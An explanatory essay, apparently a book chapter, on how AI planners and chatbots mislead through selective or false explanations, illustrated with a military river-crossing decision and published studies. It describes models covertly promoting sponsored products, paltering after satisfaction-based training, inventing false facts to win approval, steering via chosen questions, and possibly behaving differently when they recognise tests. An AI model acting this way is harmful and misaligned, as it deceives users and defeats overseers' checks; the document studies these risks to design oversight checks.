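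An adviser may also have its own aims. A staff officer may want the commander to pick the plan he wrote, and a company may instruct its language model to favour a product. The best evidence on language models comes from shopping. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using a search engine or one of five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

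| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine listing sponsored books first | 22% |
| Chatbot listing them first, with neutral descriptions | 27% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot told to promote them without being noticed | 41% |

The labels did not make a statistically significant difference. Only 22% of people in the third group and 15% in the last reported noticing any bias.

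The models rarely made outright false claims, though they often embellished. The two tactics most closely linked to success were adding caveats to the other books and describing them without enthusiasm, which Salvi and colleagues compare to "selective neglect". The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation. Still, a planner told to favour the bridge could easily treat the ford the same way, describing its mud at length and its better protection in half a sentence.

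Choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and these models were told to persuade. Without that instruction, they described sponsored and other books in much the same way. The experiments therefore show that models can steer people like this, but not that they do so unprompted.

Training can also encourage selective explanations. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied paltering, which means misleading people with literally true statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. After small Llama models were trained with rewards for immediate user satisfaction, they paltered much more often in a simulated marketplace, and the loss to users associated with paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale. Paltering also generally increased when several other models were told to serve both the user and an institution.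 All these models are old, and a language model did the judging, so the results are better evidence of the danger of rewarding satisfaction than of how current planners behave. A vendor that trained its planner on commanders' approval ratings would take a similar risk.

### Persuading with false corrections

Model reconciliation normally allows only corrections that match the planner's own model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), which introduced the method, warned that dropping this rule would let a planner deceive people.

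In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's example, the robot needs two true statements about rubble to justify its route to Dave, but a single false one would be enough. It could deny something in its own model, by telling Dave that no door connects the engine room to the pool, or invent something, such as rubble blocking that door. Either statement would leave Dave unable to think of a better route.

In the river example, suppose the commander thinks the ford takes three hours, but two obstacles she doesn't know about each add 45 minutes. The ford really takes four and a half hours and the bridge four. Telling her about one obstacle raises her estimate for the ford to only three hours and 45 minutes, still less than the bridge's four, so an honest explanation has to mention both to convince her to take the bridge. The false statement that the enemy has mined the ford would convince her on its own.

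The method can also work without requiring that the plan be the best in the planner's own model. The program then needs only the commander's beliefs and a plan to defend, so it could justify a bad plan as easily as a good one. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that somebody would have to program such behaviour deliberately. Only the omission that comes from keeping explanations short happens without such programming.

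In Chakraborti and Kambhampati's *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), 147 people recruited online imagined two teammates searching a building after an earthquake. One group imagined working with a human, another imagined working with a robot, and a third judged a robot that misled its human teammate. One question was whether it was acceptable to give a short, false explanation of a route instead of a longer, true one.

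About 60% of those with a robot teammate approved. When the researchers added that the teammate would probably find out, approval disappeared in the other two groups but not in this one. Across all the scenarios, people tended to be clearly for or against misleading a teammate, and it made little difference whether a human or a robot was misleading a human.

Participants were more tolerant of an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected, and over half approved. Such an explanation is unfaithful, and a commander who used it to predict the planner's next recommendation could be wrong. The study may overstate how much people would accept, because participants judged the act of misleading someone and were never asked to imagine being misled.

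### What a counterfactual explanation takes for granted

A true explanation can also mislead a listener who reads more into it than it contains. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify four easily overlooked assumptions, mostly using examples from lending. The river examples here are new.

| Hidden assumption | Loan | River crossing |
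|---|---|---|
| Changing an input corresponds to a clear action | An applicant raises her income by changing jobs, which cuts her length of employment | More shelling protects the force but delays it |
| The data show which changes are equally large | One lender treats $5,000 of income as equal to a year in a job, another $10,000 | A change of 0.05 in a weight may or may not equal 0.05 in a probability |
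| Only this decision matters | Staying in a job to get a loan means giving up better health insurance elsewhere | The escorts that would make the air assault best are protecting another brigade |
| The model is stable, responds in one direction and has two outcomes | Two to four years in a job helps, but five or more hurts | A software update moves the threshold, or a third crossing takes the lead |

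The first assumption is particularly risky when an explanation doesn't say which factors have to stay the same. An applicant who hears only about income may not know that her length of employment counted. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes a similar point about an applicant who assumes the bank's explanation will still hold when she is two years older.

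Barocas and colleagues argue that partial disclosure gives power to whoever decides what to disclose. A lender that explains how to qualify for a loan also has to choose which interest rate the explanation assumes, and it could choose the most profitable one. Engineers can also deliberately build systems that give misleading counterfactual explanations.

Their minimum remedy is for decision makers to disclose how they generate explanations. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to explain in the recipient's interest, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. A staff officer already owes the commander a similar duty, but a software vendor may owe her only what the contract requires. Giving people many explanations, or letting them explore the model freely, would also help, but they could eventually reconstruct the model, which firms want to keep secret. An army that buys a planner can require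 access to the model in the contract.

### Four checks

The table applies four checks to the adviser who reported only the threshold for the weight on speed. The times assume that the planner is a language model, each run takes ten seconds, and the staff does one run at a time.

| Check | Does it reveal the doubt about the enemy? | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The commander names the ford as the foil | Not by itself | Seconds |
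| The adviser gives the nearest flip for every serious rival | Only if the measure of size allows for plausible errors | About half an hour |
| A second system searches for smaller flips | Yes, if it may vary the chance and uses a suitable measure | 50 minutes or far longer |
| The staff reruns the stated flip | No, because the stated flip is true | About three minutes |

If the commander names the foil, the adviser can't compare the bridge only with an alternative added for show. But the adviser still chooses what to report about the ford. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that people who want to contest a decision need some idea of the evidence they are looking for. A commander who has no doubts about the intelligence won't ask about it. She would do better to name an assumption as well, by asking how strong the enemy at the bridge would have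 to be for the ford to be the better choice.

**Requiring the nearest flip for every serious rival** exposes an adviser who mentions only a distant flip. Hearing that the air assault would win if speed had a weight above 0.75 might reassure a commander who doesn't know that the ford wins below 0.444. A decision matrix gives these thresholds by arithmetic alone, but finding the five calculated earlier for the weights and the enemy estimate would take about 200 runs of a language model.

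This check fails if the adviser decides which rivals are serious or how to measure the size of a change. Hinns and colleagues recommend fixing such rules in advance. A staff could choose the rivals, the measure and the permitted changes before it runs the planner, just as it sets its criteria before it develops courses of action. It could also require one flip for each kind of assumption, so that the explanation still includes a doubtful fact when a weight is close to its threshold.

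An experiment with flight bookings suggests that a rule set by the user can greatly reduce biased recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated a test from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which a booking site tells a language model to favour sponsored airlines. Ten open models recommended a sponsored flight, at about twice the price, 46.9% of the time. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user asked for a neutral table of every flight and then the cheapest acceptable one. It fell to 2.4% without a table, when the user only told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight and not to discuss sponsorship, so most of the benefit probably came from the rule. The effect would probably be smaller for a choice between crossings, which has no criterion as simple as price.

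A second system can show that the adviser's explanation was selective by finding one change that flips the recommendation and is smaller than the change the adviser reported. Failing to find one proves little, because ruling it out means checking every smaller change. In one of Hinns and colleagues' examples, an auditor who checked ten cases found nothing wrong, but a check of 100 found eight in which a better explanation existed.

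Testing 30 doubtful facts one at a time, with ten runs each, would take 300 runs, or 50 minutes. Testing every combination of up to three facts would take 45,250 runs and more than five days, or about 75 minutes with 100 runs at once. The second system must also be able to run the first planner, since otherwise its tests would show only what changes its own recommendation. If both systems work from the same brief, they may both leave out the ally's consent.

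Scoring explanations for quality cannot replace this search. Hinns and colleagues compared explanations that could mention any feature with explanations that could not mention sensitive ones. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average, so they looked better by that standard.

Rerunning the stated flips catches mistakes and some lies. If a planner falsely gives mines as the reason for rejecting the ford, the staff can add to the brief that engineers have found no mines there. If the planner still recommends the bridge, the mines were not the reason. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) notes that there are no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactual explanations beyond checking this kind of validity. But a rerun tests only the stated conditions, so the speed threshold would pass every time, and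 the commander would trust the adviser more as a result.

Checking whether an explanation fits the recommendation has the same weakness. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes a simulated shopping assistant that could steer people by choosing which question to ask. A question aimed at promoting a sponsored product raised that product's share of recommendations from 40% to 70%. Language models judged 20 conversations and found that the recommendation was always consistent with the shopper's answer, but the assistant never covered the trade-offs. A planner that asked the commander only how much speed mattered could make an equally consistent case for the bridge.

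A planner might also behave differently when it recognises a test. This is a minor concern with a decision matrix, which does the same calculation whether or not it is being tested, but a serious one with a language model. More reruns would not help, because a model that recognises tests could pass 59 out of 59.

The closest evidence comes from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), in which two models had to report on a share trade based on inside information. Their preference for concealing the inside information depended on whether they were told that the manager reading the report already knew about it. This changed the preference by 59 percentage points for a Gemma model and 25 for a Qwen model when the questions were worded positively, but by only 8 points and 1 point when they were worded negatively. The experiment did not examine whether the models recognised a test,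 but the result may matter for testing because an officer who runs tests often already knows the answer, while the commander usually doesn't.

Staff can make tests harder to recognise by sending them in the same format as real requests, mixing them with ordinary work, and leaving out any sign that the reader knows the answer. These steps make special treatment less likely but cannot rule it out. For a decision as serious as a river assault, an officer should also check the most doubtful facts without using the planner, starting with who holds the bridge.
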